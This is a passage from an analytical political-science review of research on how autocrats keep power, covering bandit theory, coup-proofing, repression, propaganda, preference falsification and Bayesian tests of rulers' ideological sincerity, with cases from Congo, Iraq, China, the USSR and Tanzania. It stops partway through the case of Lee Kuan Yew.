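*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses yearly records from 650 locations to study how armed groups reacted when mineral prices jumped. In 2000, a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, raised its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price soared a few years later, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. There they sold work permits, taxed the food markets and set up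 tax offices and courts. During the coltan boom, they had dismantled such administration in nearby villages. The groups put more effort into governing people when they had to tax them directly.

Households were better off under stationary bandits when these were local militias or units of the Congolese army, but not when they were armed groups from outside. Sánchez de la Sierra links this difference to the missions of the militias and the army, which included the population's welfare. All these groups had a reason to protect the people they taxed, so the incentives Olson describes can't be the whole explanation.

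*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the time horizon by studying the FDLR, a notoriously brutal group that former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen had founded after the 1994 genocide. By 2009 it controlled nearly all of a chiefdom the size of Rhode Island. It collected about $500 a year from each village in poll tax and only about $83 from pillage. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest, from which it could raid the villages but no longer tax them. Pillage rose by 350% in those villages and did not change elsewhere. Former members of armed groups gave the same explanation as Olson. One said that some fighters prefer to pillage because "they know they cannot stay".

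The FDLR had few ties to the villagers, so affection for them probably doesn't explain its earlier restraint. Henn and colleagues also found that neither revenge nor spillover from fighting with the army explained the increase in attacks. But only 18 of the 239 villages in the sample were in the group's territory, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Evidence from whole countries is harder to interpret. *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth* (Grier and Munger, 2006) covers 134 countries between 1950 and 2003 and finds that growth in autocracies rises with the age of the regime for about 35 years and then falls. The rise is consistent with the idea that secure rulers plunder less. Olson also claimed that autocracies rarely do well for more than a generation, because no independent body can guarantee an orderly succession, and this fits the later fall. However, the age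 of a regime is a poor measure of how long its ruler expects to last, and the causation may run the other way, with growth helping regimes survive.

### Coup-proofing and deliberate bad policy

Many dictators have ruled poor countries for decades without developing them, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory. *Economic theories of dictatorship* (Debs, 2010) traces the problem to the assumption that a ruler's policies don't affect how long the ruler stays in power. If good policy makes losing power more likely, a secure and selfish ruler may choose bad policy.

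Able subordinates are part of the danger. A minister who revives a province can claim the credit and become someone opponents rally around. Since insiders carry out most forced removals, rulers put a lot of effort into coup-proofing, which means making a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. They split the security forces into rival bodies, give commands to relatives and move officials around before they can build a following. Debs cites Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire, where rulers gave subordinates short, uncertain terms in one location after another. This turned the officials themselves into roving bandits, with no reason to care about a district they would soon leave.

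Debs also shows that a ruler may gain from wasting money openly. When the ruler manages the economy well, only a very capable insider would be better off taking over, so the public can treat a bid for power as a sign of ability and support it. If the ruler squanders resources, incompetent insiders want the job too, so the public can no longer tell who would govern better and has less reason to risk an uprising. Building a useless monument might protect a ruler in this way, even if nobody admires it.

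Purges can serve the same purpose. A ruler with fewer essential supporters has fewer people to pay, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters will usually resist a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it. The ruler has to act before they can respond. On 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein gathered the country's leading officials and announced that he had discovered a plot, which he had almost certainly made up. He read out 68 names, and guards escorted the accused from the hall. The regime later executed 22 of them. The officials still in the hall cheered him once they realised they were safe, and he had a video of the meeting distributed across Iraq.

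Rulers may also hold back growth because they fear the people it enriches. In *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024), a dictator gains from investment while the country is poor, but development eventually creates an educated middle class that wants democracy. Further investment then shortens the dictator's rule, so, contrary to Olson, a dictator who looks further ahead invests less. Park cites the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee, whose government pursued efficiency in its early years but performed worse after he changed the constitution in 1972 to prolong his rule. In the model, growth continues where the middle class is no threat and investment pays well.

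Park's argument is consistent with the evidence from Congo, because villagers who paid a poll tax to an armed group were unlikely to become a middle class that could overthrow it. The effect that matters more for a particular ruler depends on whether richer subjects would mainly provide revenue or opposition.

Some harmful policies also make patronage easier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates's work on African marketing boards, state bodies that bought farmers' entire crops at fixed prices, usually below the world price. To keep farmers producing, governments then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but officials could reserve the subsidies for those who supported the government. A ruler who believed in state planning and one with no ideology could both adopt this policy, so an observer would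 have to look at who received the subsidies to tell them apart.

### Loyalty, repression and the dictator's dilemma

Rulers can also stay in power by frightening people, but frightened people hide what they think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, begins with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not tell whether they admired his playing or feared him. A dictator has the same difficulty with political support. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the dilemma as the possibility that repression makes an autocrat less secure by reducing information about discontent. Repression also makes discontent harder to act on, so a ruler could know less and still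 be safer. Which effect is larger will vary between regimes.

In Wintrobe's model, a ruler gets power over the population from both loyalty and repression. According to a review of Wintrobe's book in The Independent Review (1999), the ruler wants some mixture of power and personal consumption. The two extremes are the tinpot, who cares only about consumption, and the totalitarian, who cares only about power.

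Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Power is loyalty plus repression. A tinpot needs 80 units of power to survive. A totalitarian increases repression until any more would reduce his total power by driving away supporters. We assume this happens when repression reaches two-thirds of loyalty. Loyalty rises when the economy grows and falls when it shrinks.

| Economy | Loyalty | Tinpot's repression | Totalitarian's repression |
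|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 54 | 26 | 36 |
| Normal | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Growing | 75 | 5 | 50 |

When times are good, the tinpot needs less repression to reach 80 and spends the savings on himself. The totalitarian can repress more people without losing too much support, so his power rises from 100 to 125. In a downturn, the tinpot represses more and the totalitarian less. Wintrobe derived this contrast from a fuller model in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*. He later added the tyrant, who relies on repression and has little loyalty, and the timocrat, who cares about the population and has its loyalty. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) concluded that tinpots and timocrats repress less when the economy improves, while totalitarians and tyrants repress more. He recommended that foreign governments that don't know which type they are dealing with make aid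 and trade conditional on human rights standards that become steadily stricter.

Observers can look for this contrast when a ruler's income changes for reasons outside the ruler's control, such as a change in world prices. Capéau applied Wintrobe's model to a country that exports a single crop. The ruler buys farmers' loyalty by paying them a better price, and finances repression from the difference between that price and the world price. When the world price rises, the ruler has to decide how to divide the gain between loyalty and repression.

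This test can easily mislead. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that office-seeking rulers with unearned income may also repress more when they fear a revolution. Wintrobe's tinpot represses less because prosperity makes people more loyal, but an oil boom might enrich the ruler without reaching the public. Increased repression is therefore better evidence of a hunger for power when ordinary people have shared in the growth and no revolt seems likely. Even then, it doesn't establish why the ruler wants power. Wintrobe's totalitarian could be a believer who needs obedience to remake society or someone who enjoys being obeyed.

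Rulers also make mistakes. Wintrobe argued that the Shah of Iran was a tinpot who relaxed repression as the economy worsened, when he should have increased it, according to *Purge to succeed*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. The Shah lost power in 1979. The case fits the model's implied advice for a tinpot, but it is awkward evidence of how tinpots behave, because the Shah did what the model predicts a totalitarian would do. Using the theory for prediction therefore requires identifying the ruler's type from something other than repression, such as spending on luxury.

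### How far to trust the models

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. Its supporters claim that most of the benefits people attribute to democracy come from having a large winning coalition. Democracy and large coalitions usually occur together, so a test has to separate their effects. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the original tests used a technique that left omitted variable bias in the results, so the effects of other factors could be wrongly attributed to coalition size. The theory's developers accepted the criticism of their technique, but ran new tests and maintained that coalition size still predicts how many public and private goods a government provides.

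The support a ruler needs is also hard to measure. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in autocracies where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands. Electoral law determines roughly how many votes a democratic leader needs, but in a personalist dictatorship, an observer may only discover that a general was essential when the general defects and the ruler falls.

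The simplified formula also makes rulers look safer than they are, because the incumbent in the model always knows the exact price of loyalty, pays it and survives. The threat of exclusion is weaker where supporters have power of their own. The Argentine officers who removed Viola in 1981 belonged to a junta that outlasted him, so they had much less to fear from a change of leader than a minister whom a dictator had picked from obscurity. The 20% in the table is probably too low for a collective leadership like that.

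The models best explain patronage, coup-proofing and policies that impoverish a country while protecting its government. An observer can usually explain these without mentioning the ruler's beliefs. The models are worse at explaining why rulers destroy things that a selfish ruler would keep. Olson's bandit protects taxpayers, but the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities, abolished money and worked much of the population to death. Grier and Munger quote a similar objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power "or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic" instead of revenue. Olson himself thought that the main social costs of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, not from their palaces. His model explains why autocrats collect as much revenue as they can, but not why they want those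 things.

Survival can also be used to explain too much. In hindsight, almost any act can look like a way of staying in power: generosity won support, cruelty deterred rivals and waste confused them. It is safer to write down beforehand what a ruler with no beliefs would do in the same position, including whom that ruler would pay and whom it would be pointless to harm. Acts that match the list can be set aside. Acts that lost the ruler money or safety, with no plausible gain in protection, are the ones to examine for belief.

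Shared beliefs can also change how much a ruler must pay for support. Selectorate theory includes a term for "affinity", which covers anything that draws a supporter to a particular leader, from friendship to similar ideology, though the simplified formula sets it to zero. Supporters who would rather serve this ruler than an equally generous rival will stay for less, so even a ruler who believes none of the official doctrine has a financial reason to promote it.

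## Reading official ideology as a tool of rule

A doctrine can help a ruler win supporters who demand less in return. Rulers also use doctrine to persuade the public, display their strength, make people pretend to agree, hide how many dissent, guide officials and justify their own position. Some of these uses depend on people believing the doctrine, but others work even if nobody does, including the ruler.

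### Persuading the public

The obvious reason to spread a doctrine is to persuade people, but news that is always good persuades nobody. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) works out how much truth a ruler has to include to be believed. In its model, citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one, but can't tell which they have.

Suppose citizens think there is a 40% chance that their ruler is strong. With no further information, they would remove him. Now suppose he sets up a news service that always reports strength when he is strong, and also reports it in two-thirds of cases when he is weak. Of every 100 rulers in this position, 40 are strong and 60 are weak, and 40 of the weak ones get a good report. A good report is therefore right half the time, which is just enough to make keeping the ruler a reasonable choice. Eighty of the 100 stay in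 power, although only 40 are strong. If θ is the chance that the ruler is strong, and it is below one-half, then:

share of weak rulers who can get a good report = θ ÷ (1 − θ)

chance of staying in power = 2θ

If the service lied any more often, citizens would do better to ignore it. Persuasion also fails if the ruler can rewrite bad reports too often, which in this example means more than two-thirds of the time.

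Experiments show that persuasion can work. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed Public Security Law. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced viewers' willingness to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%. Videos opposing the law increased it by 6.6 points. The government's critics were thus at least as persuasive when people could hear them, which helps explain why regimes that rely on persuasion also censor.

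Schools may have a more lasting effect. Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks at different times in the 2000s, and the economist Davide Cantoni and co-authors compared students who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. Students who had used the new books had a higher opinion of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets.

### Showing strength

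Much propaganda is too crude to persuade anyone. Many Chinese people dislike and ridicule *Xinwen Lianbo*, the news programme that state television broadcasts nationwide at 7 p.m. every day, and the regime has kept it much the same despite many calls for reform. The political scientist Huang (2015) proposes that such programmes signal the government's strength. Filling the airwaves with material that few people want takes money and organisation, so a weak government would struggle to do it. Viewers may reject everything in the broadcast and still conclude that a government able to impose it could also crush a protest.

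The Abandoned Footnotes blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) recounts a similar argument by the historian Paul Veyne about Trajan's Column in Rome. The column's spiral frieze shows the emperor's conquest of Dacia in 184 scenes, but people on the ground can make out only the first two turns. Veyne thought the column expressed Trajan's greatness by its excess, whether or not anyone could follow the story.

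Huang tested the idea on students at a Chinese university, where courses in political education are compulsory. Only 8% said they studied even somewhat actively for these courses. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than those who remembered less, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Abandoned Footnotes points out that the reason is unclear, since able students may judge the government's strength more accurately. Huang compared students of similar academic standing, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

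In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang randomly assigned 598 Chinese internet users to see one of three real pieces of propaganda or none. The pieces were a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticised Xi, and a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked New Year gala. People who saw propaganda thought worse of the country and were keener to move abroad, but their willingness to protest was about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Huang concludes that crude propaganda can deter dissent now while building resentment that becomes dangerous if the regime's power weakens.

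China's government is strong, so the signal may be easier to believe there. *A difficult test for hard propaganda* repeated the exercise in crisis-ridden Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Respondents, even those who thought the government weak, rated crude propaganda images as stronger than neutral political messages.

### Making people pretend

Huang's students only had to sit through lectures, but Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria until his death in 2000, required people to join in. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen describes a cult that hailed Assad as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone could have believed this, and Wedeen argues that the absurdity was useful. Praise for a real achievement might be sincere, but reciting an obvious falsehood shows obedience. Syrians who chanted or put up portraits acted "as if" they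 revered Assad, which helped enforce the same behaviour on everyone else and let him rule without changing anybody's mind.

*Propaganda as Protest Prevention* found a related effect in a survey experiment in China that varied how the authorities responded to an environmental protest. Negative labels for the protesters did not change respondents' opinion of the protest, but affected their willingness to join one. Respondents apparently took the labels as a warning about what the government would tolerate.

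### Hiding dissent

When everyone professes the official ideology, nobody knows how many others are pretending. The economist Timur Kuran calls this pretence preference falsification, which means misstating in public what one wants in private because one fears the consequences of honesty. Speaking out becomes safer as more people do it, because the police can punish a lone protester more easily than one of thousands.

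Imagine ten people who all hate the regime. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. The first person protests and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two people who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins the first, then the other person who needed two joins them, and the rest follow one by one until all ten are protesting, even though nobody's private opinion of the regime has changed.

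Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Preference falsification protects a ruler by making each dissenter feel alone, but it also keeps both the ruler and outside observers from judging the regime's security by the size of its rallies. In Bucharest, the crowd turned on Ceaușescu at a rally his own government had called.

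### Guiding officials and justifying rule

No ruler can write an order for every case, but a district official who knows the doctrine can guess what superiors will reward and whom they will treat as an enemy. Officials competing to please may go further than the ruler intended. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, note that almost all the comprehensive ideologies of past autocrats defined opponents as evil, and think this was partly meant to motivate the regime's agents to use violence. A policeman may be more willing to beat someone he has been taught to see as an enemy of the people.

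Rulers also use doctrine to explain why they should be in charge. *Regime Legitimation Strategies (RLS), 1900 to 2018* (Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) measures how governments justify their rule, using yearly expert ratings of 179 countries from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. Country experts rated how far each government appealed to ideology, the leader's extraordinary qualities, performance such as economic growth, and legal rules, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("almost exclusively"). The ratings cover only what governments claim, not whether the public accepts it.

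To justify their rule, autocracies rely more than democracies on ideology and the leader's qualities, and less on performance and law. One-party regimes use ideology the most. Socialist claims rose sharply in Eastern Europe after the Second World War and collapsed at the end of the Cold War, and Africa followed a similar pattern. Nationalist claims grew in Africa and Asia after decolonisation. More recently, governments in Russia, Turkey and Cambodia have put more emphasis on the leader. V-Dem's data are weak for China, where it had only two or three experts and its scores missed even Mao's cult of personality.

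A shift in official ideology towards praising the leader deserves attention even if it convinces no one. In *Praising the leader*, Brunkert and Von Soest (2022) analysed V-Dem data for 164 countries and concluded that rulers often weaken the constraints on their power after such a shift.

### From doctrine to claims of competence

Guriev and Treisman argue that many recent autocrats need little doctrine. These "informational autocrats" stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, while censoring or buying off the educated minority who know otherwise. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore was a pioneer, and later examples include Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. To document the change, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders of non-democracies who came to power after 1945 and held it for at least five years.

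| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators with more than 10 political killings a year | 62% of those who took power in the 1980s | 28% of those who took power in the 2000s |
| Dictators with more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% (2000s) |
| Dictators facing allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% (2000s) |
| Dictators who first took office through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% (2000s) |
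| Non-democracies with an official ideology | 42% in 1983 | About 20% in the 1990s and 2000s |

Human rights groups now monitor abuses more closely, which should make recent dictators look worse, so violence may have fallen more than these figures show.

Guriev and Treisman also counted words in leaders' speeches. Words about violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of openly repressive dictators, 0.51% of those of informational autocrats and 0.65% of those of democratic leaders. For words about economic performance, the figures were 0.99%, 2.28% and 1.87%. This evidence is weaker because it compares seven openly repressive dictators with five informational autocrats. Four of the seven were Hitler, Stalin, Mussolini and Franco, so part of the difference may come from when they spoke.

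The decline of official ideology is also largely the decline of Marxism. The share of non-democracies with Marxist regimes fell from 28% to about 7%, a drop nearly as large as the net fall for all official ideologies, from 42% to 20%. Guriev and Treisman counted a doctrine only if it influenced the content of laws. The V-Dem experts, who also counted looser ideas such as nationalism, saw ideological claims increase in Russia and Serbia.

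In a later book, *Spin Dictators*, Guriev and Treisman estimated that rulers of the new kind rose from 13% of dictators in the 1970s to 53% in the 2000s, according to a review from LSE (2023). Vladimir Putin was one of their leading examples, but since 2022 Russia has been the main challenge to the theory. After the invasion of Ukraine went wrong, Guriev told Project Syndicate that Putin had completely abandoned the model in favour of fear, censorship and crude repression. In Meduza's *Putin's fear dictatorship* (2023), Treisman called Russia a "fear dictatorship" but said it still attempts some manipulation.

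*The Putin Myth* (2023) dates the change earlier, arguing that the regime had relied less on persuasion and more on fear since 2012, as worsening government undermined Putin's reputation for competence. If this is right, a ruler can rely on claims of competence only while there are results to support them, and may return to fear when the results run out. Guriev and Treisman had allowed for such reversals in 2019, when they suggested that Turkey might already have returned to open dictatorship after the 2016 coup attempt.

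### Reshaping a doctrine to fit the ruler

If a ruler treats doctrine purely as a tool, the doctrine should change when the ruler's needs change. Garibova, in a thesis at Central European University, found that regimes usually compensate for a declining economy with more ideology and a more assertive foreign policy. Yavuz, in another thesis there, analysed 1,181 speeches that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gave between 2014 and 2021. After the 2016 coup attempt, the speeches became more intensely ideological for a short time, and the change in how he described people outside the regime lasted much longer.

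North Korea's doctrine of Juche, or self-reliance, has changed more drastically. Kim Il Sung promoted the term in a speech in December 1955, while attacking rivals with ties to the Soviet Union. It allowed him to treat them as servants of a foreign power, even though he went on accepting Soviet aid. The 1972 constitution described Juche as a creative application of Marxism-Leninism. Kim's son, Kim Jong Il, became its chief interpreter as he prepared to succeed his father, which gave him a claim to power that Marxism could not provide. The regime removed Marxism-Leninism from the constitution in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and removed the word "communism" in 2009. The text of the doctrine would have been little help in predicting the Kims' behaviour, because the Kims could decide what it meant.

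### When a doctrine limits its user

Few rulers can rewrite a doctrine as freely as the Kims. One reason is that a ruler who teaches a doctrine for decades teaches it to the people who will later run the country. If textbooks can change students' political views, as they did in China, some future ministers will believe the doctrine even if the founder did not, and the regime he leaves behind may be sincerely committed to it.

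A doctrine also gives people a relatively safe way to complain. Those who would never attack the regime can demand that local officials live up to its promises, a tactic that scholars call "rightful resistance". Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, studied this in December 2022, when China dropped its Zero-COVID policy. The state had praised strict lockdowns for more than two years, then lifted nearly all restrictions within weeks of protests against them. Yang and Zhu showed 3,314 people real news reports from this period. Some saw only messages in favour of reopening, while others first saw one from the previous month in favour of lockdowns.

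Blunt orders to reopen made people think it more likely, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, that the state would accept protests against local lockdowns as legitimate. These orders alone did not measurably deter protest. Reasoned messages that cited experts for lockdowns and then experts against them lowered people's rating of the government's record on COVID by 0.16 points. When the contradictory messages were blunt slogans instead, willingness to protest fell by 0.23 points, perhaps because a government that can reverse itself without explanation looks powerful. Changing course seems to hurt a ruler who has tried to convince people more than one who has only tried to intimidate them. The effects were small, and the government abandoned the policy anyway.

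Rulers can keep more freedom of action by being vague. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that were not carried out. A specific public promise is therefore a better guide to what a ruler will do than general talk of national greatness.

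Doctrine limits a ruler most when it is the state's reason for existing. Poland and Hungary could abandon socialism and remain separate countries, but East Germany had a larger and richer capitalist Germany next door. In August 1989, Otto Reinhold, a leading theorist of East Germany's ruling party, asked what right to exist a capitalist East Germany would have beside a capitalist West Germany. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, refused to copy Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union. Honecker's colleagues removed him that October, and within a year East Germany had joined West Germany. Honecker may well have believed in socialism, but a cynic in his position would also have had good reason to defend it, because the country might not survive without it.

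## Testing whether the ruler believes the official ideology

To test the sincerity of a ruler like Honecker, an observer needs to find something that a believer would do much more often than a pretender would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much difference this makes:

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the ruler believes ÷ chance of it if the ruler is pretending)

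Suppose that 20 of every 100 dictators believe their official doctrine and the other 80 pretend to. The doctrine condemns corruption, and 60% of believers but only 10% of pretenders would jail some of their own supporters for it. That makes 12 believers and 8 pretenders, so when an observer learns that a dictator has jailed supporters for corruption, the chance that he believes rises from 20% to 60%. If the observer then learns that he lives modestly, as half of these believers and a quarter of these pretenders do, 6 believers and 2 pretenders remain, and the chance rises to 75%.

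The second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but a pretender who jails colleagues for corruption has a reason to look frugal himself. If half of the 8 pretenders who jailed supporters also live modestly, 6 believers and 4 pretenders remain. The chance that the ruler believes the ideology is then still 60%, and an observer who says 75% has counted the same evidence twice.

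### Private words

People pretend for an audience, so the strongest evidence of belief would be a ruler talking about the doctrine in the same way when there is nobody to deceive, but it is hard to know when that is the case.

Noden (2016), in *Faculty Book*, interviewed Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin, who had spent 11 years reading once-secret documents. Kotkin said that Stalin and other leading Communists spoke the same way in private as in public, and that Stalin held his convictions deeply. Stalin had acquired them as a young man in a seminary, when they were unlikely to bring him power.

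The historian J. Arch Getty published many of the party's secret papers from the 1930s in *The Road to Terror*. Kirkus Reviews observed that the Stalinists in these papers rarely departed from the language of propaganda. This fits Kotkin's view, since we might expect cynics to speak differently in private at least occasionally. But The New York Review of Books, discussing the same collection, stressed how hard it is to distinguish conviction from adaptation. For example, Nikolai Bukharin, a former party leader, wrote privately to Stalin to deny the charges against him, yet called the idea of a general purge "great and bold". This matched the official line, but he was hoping to escape execution and may not have meant it.

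Even meetings of the Politburo, the party's highest ruling body, had a wider audience. Gregory's *Bolshevik Discourse Before and After* explains that the party used transcripts of these meetings to tell its members about decisions. Speakers edited their remarks before the party sent the transcripts to the Central Committee and sometimes further. According to the Hoover Institution, the Politburo member Mikhail Kalinin said that he and his colleagues could allow themselves more leeway if nobody took a transcript. Stalin cut about half of his own remarks, many of them wisecracks, from the record of a November 1932 meeting.

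He had called that meeting to condemn officials for criticising him in private, at gatherings in flats and country houses where, by their own account, many of them had been drunk. Informers had reported them. Officials now had reason to repeat the party line even at home, so their doing so is weak evidence that they believed it. Stalin had less to fear from his colleagues, so his private words are better evidence, but he was also careful about what he left behind. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, notes that his public statements were often deliberately misleading and compares his carefully crafted personal archive to a work of art. *Soviet History During the Great Terror*, a critique of recent scholarship, argues that he often gave opponents hope in order to break their resistance. A mild remark in the minutes may have been an example of this tactic.

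The sociologist Vladimir Shlapentokh argues instead that Soviet leaders had one ideology for the public and a more realistic one for themselves, which they used to make decisions. The two accounts may partly describe different generations. At an Open Society Foundations event in 2015, Kotkin's interviewer recalled that most of the professed Communists foreigners met in the Gorbachev years were completely cynical. Evidence that Stalin believed the official ideology is therefore only weak evidence that his successors did.

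Saddam Hussein recorded thousands of his meetings and telephone calls, largely to keep track of what his ministers had promised, and he doesn't seem to have expected outsiders to hear them. American forces found the recordings after the 2003 invasion. An automated analysis compared 330,000 words of his public statements on foreign affairs with 58,000 words of private talk. It measured how hostile he thought other countries were, how hostile his own approach was, how much he felt able to control events and how nuanced he was. It scored each of these separately for world politics in general, the United States, Iran and Israel. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. The main difference is that he was more nuanced in private.

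*A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) includes a translated conversation from the mid-1990s about *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. Saddam told his colleagues that he did not think anyone had falsified its account of Zionist aims. He was less attached to secularism, which his Ba'ath party insisted on in public life. By 1986 Islamism had become so popular that he proposed a dialogue with the Muslim Brotherhood. Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?* describes the meeting about this proposal, at which senior party members could still speak quite freely. Saddam's hostility to Israel was probably sincere, but his secularism gave way when it became inconvenient, so it makes sense to test each part of a doctrine separately.

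Outside researchers have heard only a small part of the collection. *On the Record with Saddam* (Brill 2024) reports that analysts read summaries of about 7,000 recordings and chose 900 on national security to transcribe and translate. These run to nearly 2,000 hours, and scholars gained access to about 200 of them. We can therefore learn more from the available recordings about Saddam's view of his enemies than about his plans for Iraqi society. He may also have been performing for his advisers, and they were certainly careful about what they said to him. In 1991, Hussein Kamil told Saddam that his inner circle had been too scared to tell him how low the army's morale was (Woods et al.).

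### Acts that cost the ruler something

Records like these usually become available only after a ruler has died or fallen, so observers have to judge a ruler who is still in office mainly by conduct. Thorsen looks for six kinds of behaviour that make sense for a believer but would waste a self-interested ruler's money or endanger their power. The percentages below are Thorsen's own estimates of how often each kind of ruler would behave this way.

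| Behaviour | Believers | Self-interested rulers | Times likelier under belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming groups clearly inside the winning coalition | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Favouring groups clearly outside it | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Using far more violence than survival requires | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Relying on a larger or weaker coalition than necessary | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Leaving office voluntarily | 20% | 5% | 4 |
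| Having a low or moderate personal income | 30% | 10% | 3 |

Most believers would fail any one of these tests, so failing one is only weak evidence that a ruler doesn't believe the ideology. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of belief at 20%. Finding that the ruler has harmed the winning coalition for the doctrine's sake raises that chance to 67%, while finding that the ruler hasn't lowers it only to 14%.

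Harming the coalition is strong evidence of belief because the coalition keeps the ruler in office. Thorsen requires the harm to fit the official ideology and to fall on whole groups, since a ruler can sacrifice a few individuals as scapegoats to please everyone else. The ruler must also not be exchanging one power base for another. In 1974, Abdul Rahman Al-Iryani of North Yemen forced out a conservative prime minister and appointed Hassan Makki, a leftist moderniser with no following of his own. This fitted Al-Iryani's aim of uniting the country's factions, but it angered Saudi Arabia and threatened the tribal leaders who largely controlled the army. Al-Iryani lost power in a coup the same year.

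A self-interested ruler also has no reason to spend money on people who can neither help nor threaten the regime. Thorsen's example is Hugo Chávez, who promoted the rights of Venezuela's indigenous people although they made up only 2% of the population. Spending on the ruler's relatives and friends doesn't count for this test.

Extreme violence takes a lot of resources and may provoke the revolt it is supposed to prevent, so a ruler who cares only about survival has reason to avoid it. Thorsen applies this test only to rulers who proclaim an exclusionary ideology.

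When rulers can choose between coalitions, their choice can help show whether they believe the official ideology. A ruler who relies on scattered peasants when townspeople would be easier to organise may be following a doctrine. But often only one coalition is available, because a previous regime has already won over everyone else.

Leaving office is evidence of belief only if the ruler could safely have stayed and was not paid a fortune to go. Few believers leave this way, since they need office as much as any other ruler does. Fidel Castro's half-century in power is therefore poor evidence that he was a cynic.

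A modest income is the weakest of the six signs. It is evidence against greed, but a ruler who wants only power may not care about luxury. Thorsen looks at both the ruler's official salary and the ruler's own corruption. Corruption among officials is a separate matter, because even a sincere ruler may have to tolerate it to get policies carried out.

Biographers and acquaintances often say what they think drove a ruler. Thorsen uses their opinions only as a check, because it is hard to know what they are based on, and the ruler's successes or failures may have influenced them. These opinions are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's feelings. For example, the experts Thorsen interviewed in Uganda all strongly disliked the dictator Idi Amin, yet all thought he was sincerely patriotic.

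### Nyerere, Lee Kuan Yew and Pol Pot

Thorsen first applied the tests to three rulers who seemed especially likely to be believers, to find out whether any dictators are motivated by ideology.

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania from 1961 to 1985, preached a rural socialism that included the whole population, so only five of the tests apply. He built his support among poor farmers, who were hard to organise in a country about two and a half times the size of Germany with about 3,000 kilometres of railway. In 1967, he angered much of his own government with a code of conduct that banned leaders from drawing more than one salary. He then forced farmers into collectives, which turned more people against him than anything else he did. He cut his own salary to £3,000 a year, reportedly the lowest of any national leader at the time. When he stepped down, specialists on Tanzania thought he could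 have stayed in power for many more years. He passed four of the five tests. The exception was the test of whether he favoured groups outside his coalition, for which Thorsen found no clear evidence.

Most of the foreign aid to Nyerere's government came from Western countries, which disliked his ideology. This suggests that he didn't adopt socialism to win Soviet support. The collectives are more ambiguous evidence of his beliefs. Thorsen assumes that rulers don't badly misjudge important decisions, but a self-interested ruler might also have created the collectives if he wrongly expected farmers to welcome them. Nyerere's resignation and low salary are harder to explain as a self-interested ruler's mistakes.

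Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore from 1959 to 1990 and said he was interested in "what works". His aims included rapid development, clean government and rule by the most able. He brought corruption charges against senior members of his own party, including a minister in 1986. He also retired the party's founding generation, some of them unwillingly, until he was the only one left in government. Because he believed ability was inherited, he offered tax breaks to educated women who had children. The policy was unpopular and did nothing for his security. Thorsen concluded that Lee had harmed his coalition, favoured outsiders by providing free education, and left office voluntarily. Lee was well paid but lived plainly and was not corrupt, so Thorsen gave him half credit for income. His coalition was no larger than it needed to be.

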